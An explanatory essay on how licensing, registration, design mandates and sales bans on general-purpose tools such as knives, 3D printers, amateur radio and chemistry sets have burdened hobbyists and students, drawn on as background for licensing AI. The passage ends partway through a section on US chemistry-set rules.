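# How rules on general-purpose tools have treated hobbyists and students, and what this means for licensing AI

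## Ways of regulating a tool that has many uses

A general-purpose tool is a machine, kit or system that has many lawful uses but can also make something dangerous or illegal. A 3D printer can make replacement knobs and model trains, but also gun parts, and a tablet press can make vitamins or counterfeit medicines. When governments regulate such a tool to stop the few people who misuse it, the rules also affect everyone else who owns one, including students and hobbyists. Hobbyists here are people who use a tool for learning or pleasure outside any job, firm or institution. Lawmakers now face the same difficulty with capable AI models.

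Rules on general-purpose tools vary widely in how heavily they fall on amateurs. In the United States, a teenager can earn an amateur radio licence by passing a test, since the hobby is open to "qualified persons of any age", according to the Federal Communications Commission's page *Amateur Radio Service*. Under New York's 2026 rule for 3D printers, every printer sold in the state will need built-in software or hardware that checks each job for gun parts, if the state finds the technology feasible and writes its rules. The sales rule, the New York State Senate's *Three-dimensional printers* (2026), exempts only buyers who hold both a gunsmith licence and a federal firearms licence, and a teenager cannot qualify for an exemption by passing a test.

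### The instruments

Most schemes combine several kinds of regulation. Britain's plans for knife sales are a good example because they involve nearly all of them and because almost everyone owns a knife.

A licence is permission that an applicant must get from the state before buying, owning, using or (in the British plan for knives) selling something. Amateur radio operators pay a modest $35 federal fee plus, typically, $15 for the exam, according to *Becoming a Licensed Amateur Radio Operator*, a guide on a personal website. The knife plan is more demanding. According to the Home Office's *World leading licensing scheme for knife sellers* (2026), all businesses and private individuals who sell knives will need a licence, which should last three years and carry a fee that recovers the scheme's full cost. The Home Office's *Licensing for knife sales (accessible)* (2025), the consultation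 paper behind the plan, proposed that police check each applicant's criminal record and any other relevant intelligence. If the fee is flat, a hobbyist who makes and sells four knives a year may have to stop selling them, because they have far fewer sales to cover it than a department store does.

Registration is less demanding, at least on paper. A person tells the state who they are and what they own or do, and officials record it without deciding whether to allow it. In practice, registration can soon come to resemble licensing. Commander Stephen Clayman, who reviewed online knife sales for the government, recommended registration with suitability checks, and the Home Office then proposed to implement it through licensing. For an individual, the drawback of a bare register is mostly that it exposes them to official attention. Torrance and von Hippel (2015) argue in *The Right to Innovate*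 that worry about drawing an agency's attention is enough to make many people abandon a project. They don't measure this effect, but it is plausible for someone whose hobby would sound alarming to a police officer.

Transaction reporting requires sellers or importers to identify the buyer, keep a record and tell the authorities of a sale. Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 will require retailers to report bulk online purchases of knives to police. Buyers have little or no paperwork, but they risk being refused by sellers who decide that private customers aren't worth the trouble. Torrance and von Hippel count such refusals among the burdens on people who tinker at home. Someone ordering to a home address looks odd simply because they lack the purchasing office and supplier account that a university has.

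A design mandate allows a product to be sold only if it has a specified safeguard built in. Makers and sellers carry the legal duty. Buyers pay a higher price and lose any lawful use that the safeguard blocks by mistake. The burden is far heavier for people who build or alter their own equipment, because they take on the maker's duty. Torrance and von Hippel give the example of requiring a crash test before a modified car may use public roads. The test is an ordinary business expense for a manufacturer, but only a few wealthy car modifiers could afford it.

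A sales ban forbids selling a product, either to anyone or to some class of buyer. In England and Wales, selling a knife to anyone under 16 became an offence in 1996, and Parliament raised the age to 18 in 2006. Under-18s who obey the law can't get a knife unless an adult buys it for them. The Home Office reports that others have bought knives online with adults' identity documents, and that some of those knives were then used in homicides. The ban therefore stops a law-abiding 17-year-old who wants to carve spoons more reliably than it stops the young people it was meant to stop.

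The remaining option is to punish only misuse and leave the tool itself unrestricted. Hobbyists then face no requirements before they use the tool, provided the offence is defined clearly enough that they know what is illegal. Governments abandon this approach when the harm stays high. Although stabbing was already illegal, the Home Office counted 51,527 knife-enabled offences in the year to June 2025, and knives or sharp instruments were involved in 38% of the 518 homicides police recorded.

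### Points of control

A rule can apply to the maker, the seller, the buyer, the user, the material, the design file or the finished product, and this choice often matters more to an amateur than the type of rule. American radio law mainly regulates the user. The FCC tests operators but mostly leaves their equipment alone. Amateurs design, build and modify their own stations, and their transmitters generally do not need FCC equipment authorisation. Gun law in the United States has tended to regulate the finished weapon and the person who makes it. PBS's *First of its kind law in New York could block 3D printers* reports that about a third of states ban or regulate home-built firearms without serial numbers, and that New York's printer law is unusual because it targets the equipment.

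Officials have a good practical reason to regulate a tool near its source. One option in the knife consultation would have sent every imported blade through authorised importers in Britain, and the Home Office noted that a relatively small number of importers is easier to monitor. Those few firms would handle the paperwork, but everyone further down the supply chain would depend on them choosing to serve them. The plan announced in November 2026 bars private individuals from applying for an import licence, so a cook who wants a knife from a small foreign workshop will presumably need the workshop or a dealer to hold one.

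Controls also tend to multiply. The Home Office proposed import licences because it expected rules on domestic sellers to lead people to buy from abroad. It extended seller licences to private individuals because it feared that unscrupulous people would otherwise buy in bulk and resell to children. Both worries are reasonable, but acting on them meant that a measure aimed at rogue dealers also covered a person selling a used cleaver.

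### Capability and purpose

How a rule defines a tool determines how many harmless owners the rule covers. A definition based on capability includes anything that can be used for the regulated purpose, while one based on purpose includes only what is designed, marketed or mainly used for it.

Scotland already licenses businesses that sell non-domestic knives, which is close to defining the regulated knives by purpose, so a shop that sells only bread knives needs no licence. The new British plan defines them by capability and covers knives and "bladed articles" generally. The Home Office presents this coverage of the full market as an advantage. During the consultation, the housewares trade body BHETA warned its members in *Final Reminder* (2026) that licensing could reach cutlery, garden tools and craft tools. After the announcement, ShootingUK noted in *Knife sales licence for every UK seller*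 (2026) that the government had named no exemption for the knives deer stalkers use. Details are still open, and the Home Office says it is working with interested groups, including heritage collectors.

For the sales rule, the New York State Senate's *Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (2026) defines "three-dimensional printer" to include any machine that can follow a digital design file to reshape an object by subtractive manufacturing, or cutting material away. That definition covers a computer-controlled lathe, although machinists don't call it a printer. A hand-cranked lathe can cut the same steel but isn't covered because it doesn't read a file. Elsewhere, the same text uses a definition based on purpose, covering parts "designed and intended" to turn a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun.

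Both approaches have drawbacks. A purpose definition leaves gaps that a determined person will find, because a bread knife can kill and a seller can relabel a combat knife as camping equipment. A capability definition closes those gaps but covers nearly everyone, so lawmakers then have to write exemptions. Amateurs' problems usually start with these exemptions, because the easiest ones to write and verify depend on an occupation or an institution, and a hobbyist has neither to show.

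Other exemptions have applied regardless of who a person worked for. Torrance and von Hippel described several in 2015: parts of the radio spectrum open to unlicensed experiment, airspace below 400 feet and far from airports for small hobby aircraft, and a Utah building code that let an inspector approve an unconventional material once satisfied that it was safe.

### Chilling effects and how to detect them

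A chilling effect is lawful activity that people give up because of a rule's cost, delay, stigma or legal risk. The phrase developed in American free-speech law, where it has a narrower meaning. *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) traces the term to a 1951 article by Paul Freund. It attributes the standard theory to the legal scholar Frederick Schauer, who held that people are chilled when fear of a legal penalty deters them from doing something lawful. Penney thinks this explains too little, because people also conform to what they believe others approve of. On that view, a hobby could shrink because neighbours find it suspicious, even without any threat of prosecution. Penney also predicts that the effect grows as the threat becomes more personal, so a police visit to one named chemist would have a stronger effect than a new paragraph in a statute.

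The concept is little help to a hobbyist in an American court. According to *Chill*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, judges have very rarely struck down an otherwise valid law for chilling anything but speech, and even for speech the Supreme Court has never settled how much proof is needed. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), lawyers and journalists told the Court that fear of interception was inhibiting their confidential conversations, but the Court held that this did not entitle them to sue.

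A rule's deterrent effect is hard to measure because people who never start a project leave no record. Torrance and von Hippel contrast a proposed European rule against modified cars, which threatened a visible hobby, with old building codes, which deter houses that nobody ever designs. National surveys had estimated that British consumers spend $5.2 billion a year, in money and time, on products they invent or adapt for themselves. About 8% of the projects involved vehicles, so Torrance and von Hippel put the activity under threat from the car rule at some $416 million a year. The surveys can't show how much of that activity would stop, and they leave out school students because they covered only people over eighteen. They are more useful for showing how small individual budgets are. The average American who invents or adapts products spent $1,725 a year, unpaid hours included, so a compliance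 cost of a few hundred dollars would be large by comparison.

Officials often have no figures either. *Defamation's 'chilling effect'*, a presentation on British libel law, cites the Ministry of Justice's 2012 admission that nobody officially counted how many defamation cases reached full trial. The Cato Institute's *The Surveillance State's First Amendment Problem is No Longer Theoretical* recounts that the US government told its own privacy oversight board it had "no reliable way" to assess whether one of its surveillance programmes chilled speech. When the FCC (2000) simplified the amateur radio licence, it acknowledged that requirements can deter people but gave no figure. One stated aim was to remove unnecessary requirements that "may discourage or limit individuals" from becoming trained operators.

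Hobbies also decline for reasons unrelated to the law. Children find other things to do, a specialist shop closes when its owner retires, or a finished product becomes cheaper than the parts. If the number of hobbyists falls after a new rule, that alone is weak evidence that the rule caused the fall.

Several kinds of record can still help. Licence counts are the best where every participant needs a licence, but they lag. An American radio licence runs for ten years, so an operator who loses interest in year two can still be counted for another eight. Refusal figures include people who applied and were turned down, but miss those who saw the form and decided not to apply. Product withdrawals have a date and sometimes a stated reason, but makers also withdraw products that sell slowly. Prosecutions show how the authorities use a rule, but a low number may mean that people comply, that nobody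 enforces the rule, or that the activity has largely ceased.

Researchers can survey people about why they stopped. *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, Penney's introduction to a later book, cites a study of over 2,200 American social media users after the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a consulting firm had harvested Facebook profiles. Some 42% said they had changed their behaviour on Facebook. These answers are self-reported, and a survey of current hobbyists would also miss those who had already left.

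Before-and-after comparisons avoid relying on memory. Penney's research examined how people used Wikipedia around June 2013, when Edward Snowden's leaks revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, and found that readers were deterred from looking things up. The method needs an event with a known date and a count that began before it, and few hobbies have such a count. It also needs an estimate of the existing trend. When the Home Office announced licensing for knife sellers, knife crime in Britain had already fallen 11% since June 2024, so a further fall would not by itself show that licensing worked. The same caution applies to a fall in the number of hobby knifemakers. Evidence becomes persuasive when several of these records change around the date of a rule and comparable places without the rule see no such change.

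### Five tools that differ in kind

Amateur radio, home chemistry, pill presses, gun-making kits and 3D printers pose different problems, and few of the rules on them are licences in the strict sense. Radio differs most from the others because a transmitter fabricates nothing and the usual harm is interference with other people's signals. It is instructive because the state trusted users who had passed a test, and because the licence produces a running count of hobbyists. In home chemistry the danger lies more in the material than in any machine, and the same bottle may be used for a school experiment or a bomb. Pill presses are an example of a machine regulated through transaction reporting. Rules on gun kits depend on deciding at what stage a box of unfinished parts becomes a firearm. The 3D printer is the most general machine of the five, and the one in which lawmakers want a built-in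 safeguard that checks every job its owner sends.

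## Amateur radio, where hobbyists have their own licence

Anyone in the United States may buy an amateur radio and listen to it, but they need a federal licence to transmit. Applicants must pass a multiple-choice test, and there is no minimum age. The idea of licensing amateurs came out of a dispute between them and the US Navy in the years before the First World War, when many of them were teenagers.

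### Interference and the Radio Act of 1912

Until late 1912 no American law restricted radio transmitters, and a schoolchild could build one. White's *Pioneering Amateurs (1900-1917)* mentions two Boston eighth-graders whose set had a range of eight miles in 1904. By 1910 a trade magazine estimated that Chicago had at least 800 amateur stations. Their spark transmitters spread energy across many wavelengths, so a careless operator could drown out everyone nearby.

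The Navy had the most trouble with amateurs. In 1907 the authorities found no legal way to stop an amateur who was deliberately jamming the Washington Navy Yard station. Two years later amateurs blocked the Navy's attempt to contact its fleet as it returned from a voyage around the world, and a newspaper reported that others had sent fake messages about a shipwreck. The Navy's own equipment, which White describes as primitive, was partly to blame. Some amateurs had handled naval messages when the Navy's stations were out of order.

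People disagreed about how to stop the interference. The inventor Lee de Forest wanted amateurs with crude spark sets off the air. H. LaVerne Twining, who wrote a 1909 book on wireless, thought the interference showed only that everyone needed equipment that tuned more sharply. Chicago's amateurs had their own rules, one of which was "Don't interfere with commercial stations, or one day you will miss your antennae."

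Some of the bills before Congress would have abolished amateur transmitters. According to White's website, United States Early Radio History, the bill that became law had no provision for amateurs when it was introduced in December 1911, but Congress added one before passing it. The sinking of the *Titanic* in April 1912 made some kind of radio law urgent. President Taft signed the Radio Act on 13 August 1912, and it took effect four months later.

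The Radio Act (U.S. Congress, 1912) barred private stations with no commercial purpose from using wavelengths above 200 metres or more than one kilowatt of power. This left all shorter wavelengths open, although *Ham Radio History*, from the American Radio Relay League (ARRL), the national association for amateurs, describes the rule as confining amateurs to a single wavelength. Most people then believed that longer waves travelled farther, so the shorter ones seemed to be of little use. Amateurs began transatlantic tests in 1921, and short waves turned out to cross oceans on modest power.

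By the early 1920s many amateurs believed that officials had chosen 200 metres to kill the hobby. White doubts this. Hugo Gernsback, who sold radio parts to amateurs and campaigned for them, claimed to have proposed the 200-metre limit himself in February 1912.

The details of the law also look more like an attempt to manage amateurs than to get rid of them. The government could not penalise an amateur for a badly tuned signal until it had tested the transmitter, notified the owner in writing and allowed time to adjust it. The Department of Commerce's *Regulations Governing Radio Communication* (1913) exempted receive-only sets, let amateurs operate while their applications were pending, and created a separate class of station for technical and training schools. Unlicensed learners could use a station under the supervision of a licensed operator, who was answerable for their mistakes. Amateurs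 with two years' experience could apply for longer wavelengths and higher power if their work promised some benefit beyond their own amusement.

Nobody knows how many amateurs gave up, because officials had no register of them before licensing began. The figures in circulation came from interested parties such as Gernsback, who wrote to the *New York Times* in March 1912 on behalf of "400,000 Wireless Amateurs". Popular histories describe an initial drop, then growth to more than 6,000 amateurs on the air by 1917, whereas White describes steady growth once licensing started.

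### Closed in wartime

Every licence under the 1912 Act allowed the President to close the station in time of war. In April 1917 radio inspectors used that power to order amateurs to shut their stations, disconnect the equipment and lower their antennas to the ground. The order, printed in *War!* (1917) in the ARRL's magazine *QST*, also covered receivers. Amateurs could not transmit again until November 1919, according to ARRL's *Centennial of Amateur Radio Blackout for World War I Occurs on April 6* (2017), and they first had to renew licences that had expired during the war.

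Amateurs lost two and a half years on the air and nearly lost more. In 1918 the Secretary of the Navy sought control of all American radio. By then licensed hobbyists had a national association, the ARRL, that could organise them, and QRZ, a website for amateurs, credits a letter-writing campaign by ARRL members and their families with helping to defeat the plan.

Congress replaced the 1912 Act in 1927, and in 1934 it passed the Communications Act, which created the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and still governs radio today. Both laws kept the government's power to close stations. In June 1940, the FCC forbade the country's roughly 55,000 licensed amateurs to talk to foreign stations (*Foreign Amateur Communication Banned*, 1940). On 8 December 1941, the day after the attack on Pearl Harbor, it suspended amateur radio altogether. The announcement, reported in QST's *War Comes*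 (1942), included a procedure for putting stations essential to defence back on the air. The government still drew heavily on amateurs for the war, and about 15,000 were in the armed forces by 1942, according to ARRL's *Surfin Emergency Radio Service During the War*.

The closures show that licensing has a drawback besides fees. A government with a list of every lawful operator and a clause in each licence can stop a hobby in a day. Presidents kept that power after the war. *Executive Order 10312* (Truman, 1951) quotes a section of the 1934 Act that lets a president suspend the rules for any or all stations in a national emergency.

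### Getting a licence today

The FCC's current rules are in the eCFR's *Part 97—Amateur Radio Service*, which lists five purposes: emergency communication, advancing radio technology, improving operators' skills, maintaining a reserve of trained people, and international goodwill. It defines amateurs as people interested in radio "solely with a personal aim and without pecuniary interest". Most laws on general-purpose tools don't mention hobbyists, but Part 97 was written for them.

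A newcomer starts with the Technician exam, which has 35 questions and a pass mark of 26. The questions come from a public pool, which the rules require to be at least ten times the size of the exam. The pool in use since 1 July 2026 has 409 questions, according to ARRL's *New Technician Question Pool Takes Effect July 1* (2026). A candidate can therefore read every possible question beforehand. A fair criticism is that someone with a good memory could pass without understanding much about radio, but the public pool also lets a student prepare without a course or laboratory.

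Licensed volunteers run the exams. In 1913 candidates usually sat them at navy yards, army posts and customhouses, and until the 1980s they generally had to do so in front of FCC staff. Now at least three volunteer examiners supervise each session, in person or remotely, and mark the answers. Each must be 18 or over and accredited by an organisation that has an agreement with the FCC. Volunteers who want their hobby to grow have some reason to be generous, so the rules forbid them to test close relatives or take payment beyond expenses. The FCC can also retest any licence holder and cancel the licence if they fail or don't turn up.

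The examiners' organisation then sends the results to the FCC, which charges its fee and issues a call sign, a unique set of letters and numbers that identifies the station. On 3 December 2026 the FCC raised the fee for a new or renewed licence from $35 to $45, according to ARRL's *FCC Increases Amateur Application Fees for Inflation* (2026). The increase takes effect thirty days after publication in the *Federal Register*. A licence lasts ten years, so the increase adds a dollar a year.

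The FCC now issues three classes of licence, and each exam adds to the one before.

| Class | Exam | What the holder may use |
|---|---|---|
| Technician | 35 questions, 26 to pass | All amateur bands above 50 MHz, plus a few shortwave segments at up to 200 watts |
| General | 35 more questions, 26 to pass | Most of the shortwave frequencies, with up to 1,500 watts on most of them |
| Amateur Extra | 50 more questions, 37 to pass | The remaining segments |

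The steps between licence classes roughly follow how much interference an operator could cause. Signals above 50 MHz usually stay local, while a shortwave signal can interfere with someone on another continent. Some of the divisions are harder to explain. For example, Technicians may transmit only in Morse code on several shortwave segments, although no licence exam has tested Morse since 2007.

### Building and modifying

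Since amateurs' transmitters generally need no FCC approval, the legal limits apply to the signal. Below 30 MHz, for example, any stray emission from a recently installed transmitter must be at least 43 decibels weaker than the main signal, which means no more than about one twenty-thousandth of its power. If a stray emission still causes harmful interference, the operator has to fix it. Operators can choose how to meet the standard, so a student can use a borrowed instrument and a filter instead of a manufacturer's test equipment and production line.

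The rules treat new digital modes similarly. An amateur can invent a way of encoding data and use it on frequencies where data is allowed, if its technical characteristics are publicly documented. On some higher bands, operators may also use unlisted codes, but an FCC regional director can order them to stop or to keep a readable record of what they send.

In return, amateurs give up anonymity, privacy and profit. They must transmit their call sign at least every ten minutes during a conversation and again at the end. The FCC's public database links that call sign to a name and mailing address, which may bother a parent signing up a child. Amateurs may not encode messages to hide their meaning, with narrow exceptions such as commands to a satellite. With some exceptions, they also may not transmit for pay or on behalf of an employer. They must let the FCC inspect their station on request.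 An amateur who disrupts radio or television reception for neighbours who have decent receivers must stay off the frequency causing the interference from 8 p.m. to 10:30 p.m.

The ban on secrecy lets amateurs police themselves, because any of them can listen in, identify the speaker and complain. But a student who wants to send encrypted sensor readings, or test a product they hope to sell, has to use another radio service.

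The licence also gives hobbyists some protection. Under Part 97, state and local governments can regulate amateur antennas, such as a backyard mast, only as much as a legitimate purpose requires. They must reasonably accommodate the antennas and can't use planning rules to prevent amateur communication.

Recent changes to these rules have been small. In January 2026 the FCC published amendments that opened a narrow shortwave segment near 5.36 MHz to amateurs at very low power. In September 2026 it began an inquiry into human exposure to radio energy. According to ARRL's *FCC and HHS Initiate New Proceedings on RF Exposure* (2026), the inquiry does not change amateurs' duties for now.

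### Morse code and the barriers to entry

Requiring amateurs to pass a Morse test made sense in 1912, when nearly all radio traffic was in Morse. An amateur who couldn't read it would not recognise a distress call or an order to stop transmitting. The test remained for decades after it had stopped serving that purpose, partly because international radio rules required it for shortwave operators until 2003.

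In 1951 the FCC created two licences that let newcomers start with limited privileges. The Novice licence was for beginners and required a short written test and Morse at five words a minute. Novices could use only low power and a few frequencies, and they had a year to qualify for a higher licence. The Technician licence was meant for people who wanted to experiment on the higher frequencies.

The FCC moved in the other direction in the late 1960s with a policy called incentive licensing. It reserved parts of the shortwave bands for the Advanced and Extra classes to encourage operators to study for harder exams. The FCC created this incentive largely by taking frequencies away from General licensees who were already using them, and many resented it. Some amateurs still blame the policy for slow growth in those years. Citizens Band radio, a short-range service that required no exam, was attracting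 beginners at the same time, so the two effects are hard to separate.

After that the requirements eased. In 1991 the FCC let people become Technicians without a Morse test, and in 2000 it cut the required speed for every other class to five words a minute. It abolished the test entirely in February 2007. People who had spent months learning the code complained that the hobby was lowering its standards. Yet amateurs still use Morse, and for most of the operators the FCC wanted to encourage, learning the code had little to do with preventing interference.

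### What the licence counts show

Because every operator needs a licence, amateur radio has better figures than other hobbies. Time's *Radio Hams Across the Iron* described the hobby shortly after the Second World War, when it had only about 80,000 licensed operators and was gaining 200 a month. The modern figures come from the FCC's database, as reported in ARRL's *US Amateur Radio Numbers Continue to Soar* (2016), *US Amateur Radio Population Grows Slightly in 2018* (2019) and *FCC License Counts* (2026).

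| Date | Individual licences | Source |
|---|---|---|
| June 1940 | about 55,000 | FCC |
| Late 1940s | about 80,000 | Time |
| December 2005 | 662,600 | calculated from ARRL |
| December 2015 | 735,405 | ARRL |
| December 2018 | 755,430 | ARRL |
| 10 April 2026 | 735,304 | ARRL |

Amateur radio's long growth from 1940 shows that a hobby can be large even when its licence requires a test, but we can't tell from that growth how large the hobby would have been without the test.

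The end of the Morse requirement in 2007 is the best natural experiment in the series, but still a weak one. The number of licences rose every year from 2007 to 2015, and the ten-year increase to 2015 was 11%. The US population grew by about 8% over the same decade, so amateurs became only slightly more common. A large jump was unlikely because beginners had been able to avoid Morse since 1991. The 2007 change mattered more to Technicians who wanted a higher class of licence.

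The figures by class fit that explanation. Between the end of 2018 and April 2026, the total fell by about 20,000, but General licences rose by about 9,000 and Extra licences by more than 10,000. Technician licences fell by nearly 23,000, and Novice and Advanced licences, which the FCC no longer issues, also declined.

Ten-year licence terms make these trends hard to interpret. The FCC introduced its current application fee in 2022, during the period of decline, but it would be premature to blame the fee, because most people whose licences were still valid hadn't yet had to pay it.

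The net changes understate turnover. The FCC issued 31,576 new licences in 2018, while the total grew by only about 7,300, which implies that roughly 24,000 people died, let their licences lapse or otherwise left the database. Not everyone who remains is active. *U. S. Amateur Radio Data*, a hobbyist's website, reports that 62 of the letters posted to 238 licensees in 2016 came back because of bad addresses. Its estimate that only about 558,000 licensees are really amateurs rests on that small sample and on the assumption that people with outdated addresses have left the hobby, though they may just have moved house.

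### Rules aimed at other people's misuse

Amateurs have twice faced equipment rules because of problems caused mainly by others. In the 1970s, Citizens Band (CB) radio became a craze, and some users bought illegal amplifiers to transmit at far more than the few watts the law allowed. CB operates around 27 MHz, next to the amateur band that begins at 28 MHz, so a seller could label an amplifier as amateur equipment and sell it to CB users.

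The FCC responded in 1978 by requiring approval for amplifiers that worked below 144 MHz and banning manufacturers from selling ones that covered 24 to 35 MHz. That range included a whole amateur band, so amateurs could no longer buy ready-made amplifiers for a band they were entitled to use. They could still build or modify their own, up to one unit of a given model each year.

The FCC narrowed the restriction in 2006. Under the current eCFR text, a commercial amplifier must not amplify signals between 26 and 28 MHz, must be hard to modify to do so, and may multiply the input power by no more than about 32. At that limit, a four-watt CB set could produce less than 130 watts, while an amateur with a 50-watt transmitter could still reach the legal maximum of 1,500. There is no longer an annual limit on home-built units. A licensed amateur may build or modify an amplifier for an amateur station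 without certification, but anyone else needs certification to build or modify one that works below 144 MHz.

This exemption works because hobbyists have a credential they can show. A 15-year-old with a Technician licence qualifies on the same terms as an engineer. The rule still restricts amateurs who buy their equipment, since the limit on amplification applies even to someone with a very low-power transmitter and no interest in CB.

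The licence was much less useful in the dispute over Wi-Fi routers. In 2014 the FCC tightened its rules for equipment in the 5 GHz band after some devices interfered with the weather radars that warn airports of dangerous winds. Manufacturers had to secure the software so that owners couldn't make a device transmit outside its approved frequencies and power. In guidance from March 2015, the FCC asked manufacturers how they prevented the installation of third-party firmware. Firmware is the software that runs a device, and the FCC named DD-WRT, a popular replacement for the original router firmware.

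Many people use such firmware for reasons unrelated to the radio, such as fixing security holes after a manufacturer stops issuing updates. Some amateurs reprogram cheap routers to build data networks on amateur frequencies. These amateurs and a group of prominent network engineers protested that manufacturers would comply in the cheapest way, by locking the whole device.

The FCC revised its guidance in November 2015 and explained that it wanted to block only changes that took the radio outside its approved limits. The worry about manufacturers was still justified. TP-Link, a large router maker, locked its American models in 2016 and attributed this to the FCC's rules. That August, it paid $200,000 to settle an FCC case over routers that users could set to exceed the power limits. In the settlement, it also agreed to work with developers and chipmakers on allowing third-party firmware again.

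The amplifier rule included a written exemption for amateurs. In the router case, their freedom depended on what manufacturers chose to sell, because a firmware lock restricts licensed and unlicensed owners alike.

### Enforcement

Early radio inspectors prosecuted hobbyists. The Bureau of Navigation's *Radio Service Bulletin* reported that a federal court fined A. W. Eaton of Los Angeles in November 1914 for operating without a licence. He had argued that the federal law didn't apply because his signal couldn't leave California or disturb nearby commercial stations. The court convicted him because he could spoil licensed amateurs' reception of signals from other states, so the licence gave amateurs a claim against other amateurs who interfered with them.

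The penalties in the bulletin are mostly mild. After a tour of Los Angeles stations in the winter of 1915 to 1916, the Secretary of Commerce suspended the licences of four amateurs for using wavelengths above 200 metres, fined three others for the same offence and let one off. Elsewhere officials tolerated minor violations. In 1916 the department praised an Atlanta radio club for its cooperative spirit, even though the club's president had written that many members were using longer wavelengths than the law allowed, but taking care not to disturb anyone.

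The FCC still tends to begin with a letter, and how it treats someone depends on which radio service they are using. In August 2026 it sent a notice of violation to a Georgia man who had linked nearly two dozen repeaters, stations that retransmit signals over a wider area, and gave him 20 days to explain himself. ARRL's *FCC Cites GMRS Licensee for Illegal Linked Repeater Network* (2026) reports that he also has an amateur licence, and linking repeaters is legal in the amateur service. But he had linked his in the General Mobile Radio Service (GMRS), which has only eight pairs of repeater channels for the whole country.

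The FCC is harsher when safety is at stake. In 2022 it proposed a $34,000 fine for a licensed amateur who had transmitted on frequencies that crews were using to fight a wildfire in Idaho. Passing a test evidently doesn't guarantee good judgement, but the FCC usually has a licensed amateur's name and address, and it can take the licence away.

### Schools, children and the people who never apply

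Part 97 lets an unlicensed person speak over an amateur station while a licensed operator is present and supervising, so schools can put children on the air before any of them has a licence. The 1913 regulations made a similar allowance for apprentices. A teacher may be paid while using a station in class, despite the general ban on paid operation. A school club can hold its own station licence if it has at least four members, a few organising documents and a licensed trustee.

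A child can also qualify alone. ARRL's *10-Year-Old Receives Ham License and More* (2026) describes an Arizona boy who passed the Technician exam that August. He belonged to a local youth radio club, and another club gave him a donated transceiver, so he had more help than many children. Older students have a financial reason to get a licence. The ARRL's foundation accepts scholarship applications only from licensed amateurs, and it awarded 163 scholarships worth $813,000 in 2026, according to ARRL's *150+ College Scholarships from the Amateur Radio Community* (2026).

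The licence may still deter newcomers. When the FCC simplified the system in 2000, it accepted that unnecessary requirements could put people off. A teenager can start programming within minutes, whereas a would-be amateur has to study, find an exam session, pay and wait for a call sign. The FCC's database doesn't include people who lose interest along the way.

Radio services that require no exam offer a rough comparison. In its 2026 notice on GMRS, the FCC counted more than 300,000 active licensees in that service and millions of users of the Family Radio Service, which covers simple walkie-talkies and needs no licence. Many people evidently want to use a radio without taking a test, but most of them probably want to keep in touch on a hike or a building site and would never have built a transmitter. They must use approved equipment within tight limits, while an amateur who passes a 35-question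 exam may design their own.

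## Chemistry sets and home laboratories in the United States

The United States has no licence for home chemists like the one for amateur radio operators. Some European governments license private buyers of certain restricted chemicals, but an American hobbyist can't take a test to show a shop or fire inspector that they are competent. Federal law mostly regulates what companies sell to households. State and local officials deal with home laboratories, often under rules meant for drug makers or businesses.

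When Congress began regulating household chemicals in 1960, it wrote an exception for chemistry sets. The sets declined shortly afterward. Chemists, many of whom discovered the subject through these sets, often blame regulation for the decline.

### What the sets contained

The Porter Chemical Company of Hagerstown, Maryland, released its first Chemcraft sets in 1915. A. C. Gilbert, who had invented the Erector Set construction toy, began selling a rival set in 1920. According to the magazine history *Chemistry at Play* (Distillations, 2010), a typical set held assorted chemicals, a small balance, a rack of test tubes, an alcohol lamp and a booklet of experiments. In the 1950s Porter offered 10 to 15 sets in any one year. They ranged from 10 pieces to more than 100, and prices started at $1.

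Most of this was harmless, but Smithsonian magazine's *The Rise and Fall and Rise of the Chemistry Set* lists some exceptions, including the deadly poison sodium cyanide, glassblowing kits that came with a blowtorch, and "atomic" sets with uranium ore. The best-known atomic set is Gilbert's Atomic Energy Laboratory, released in 1950. According to Wikipedia's *Chemistry set*, it included a Geiger counter and a cloud chamber, which makes the tracks of radiation visible. The set was unusual even then, though people like to cite it as proof of how much children were once allowed to do.

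Later sets were much tamer. A 1992 set bearing the Smithsonian Institution's name had safety goggles, plastic instead of glass, and warning labels larger than the names of the chemicals. Its box described it as "the safest chemistry set made". By 2010 most sets were smaller and had fewer chemicals, and many advertised that they had none. Some expensive sets were exceptions. The $240 CHEM C3000 from Thames & Kosmos had glassware and a manual with 387 experiments, though it left out hydrochloric and sulfuric acid. An international toy standard, ISO's *Safety of toys* (2023), now limits the amounts of certain substances in chemistry sets.

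### Labels, bans and an exception

The Federal Hazardous Substances Act (1960) began as a labelling law. It covers household products that are toxic, corrosive, flammable, irritating or otherwise hazardous, if they could cause substantial injury in any reasonably foreseeable use, including a child swallowing them. Because this definition is based on the harm a product can cause, it covers drain cleaner as well as chemistry sets. The label must name the chemical, state the main hazard and give precautions. Corrosive, highly toxic and extremely flammable substances must carry the word "DANGER".

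Congress went further in the Child Protection Act of 1966, which banned any toy or other children's article containing a hazardous substance that a child could get at. On its own, that rule would have outlawed nearly every useful chemistry set. In 1969 the Child Protection and Toy Safety Act extended the ban to toys with electrical, mechanical or thermal hazards.

The sentence of the statute that imposes the ban also provides that regulators "shall" exempt articles, "such as chemical sets", which "by reason of their functional purpose require the inclusion of the hazardous substance involved". The exemption also covers articles, such as burners, that necessarily present an electrical, mechanical or thermal hazard. Regulators therefore have no discretion to ban chemistry sets as a class.

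The exception covers a set only if it carries adequate directions and warnings and its maker intends it for children mature enough to read and follow them. Congress didn't specify an age, so a 10-year-old can own a set. The Code of Federal Regulations (2017) requires each container to name its hazardous chemical and carry the right signal word and warnings. The carton and the front of the manual must also carry a boxed notice saying that the set is "Not to be used by children except under adult supervision".

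In 1972 Congress created the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), which took over the hazardous substances law. Its *Exemptions from classification as banned hazardous substances* (2014), a regulation that dates from September 1973, exempts chemistry sets and their replacement parts. It separately exempts laboratory chemicals "intended and used for educational purposes", so schools don't have to rely on toy sets. Both exemptions are based on purpose, and they cover amateurs as well as institutions because the exempt article is the set itself, which anyone may buy.

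Congress passed the Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act of 2008 with lead in mind. As the CPSC's *Children's Products Containing Lead* (2009) explains, the act lowered the lead limit for products intended mainly for children 12 and under in steps, from 600 parts per million in February 2009 to 100 in August 2011, unless the commission found the last step technically infeasible. Manufacturers also had to pay independent laboratories to test children's products.

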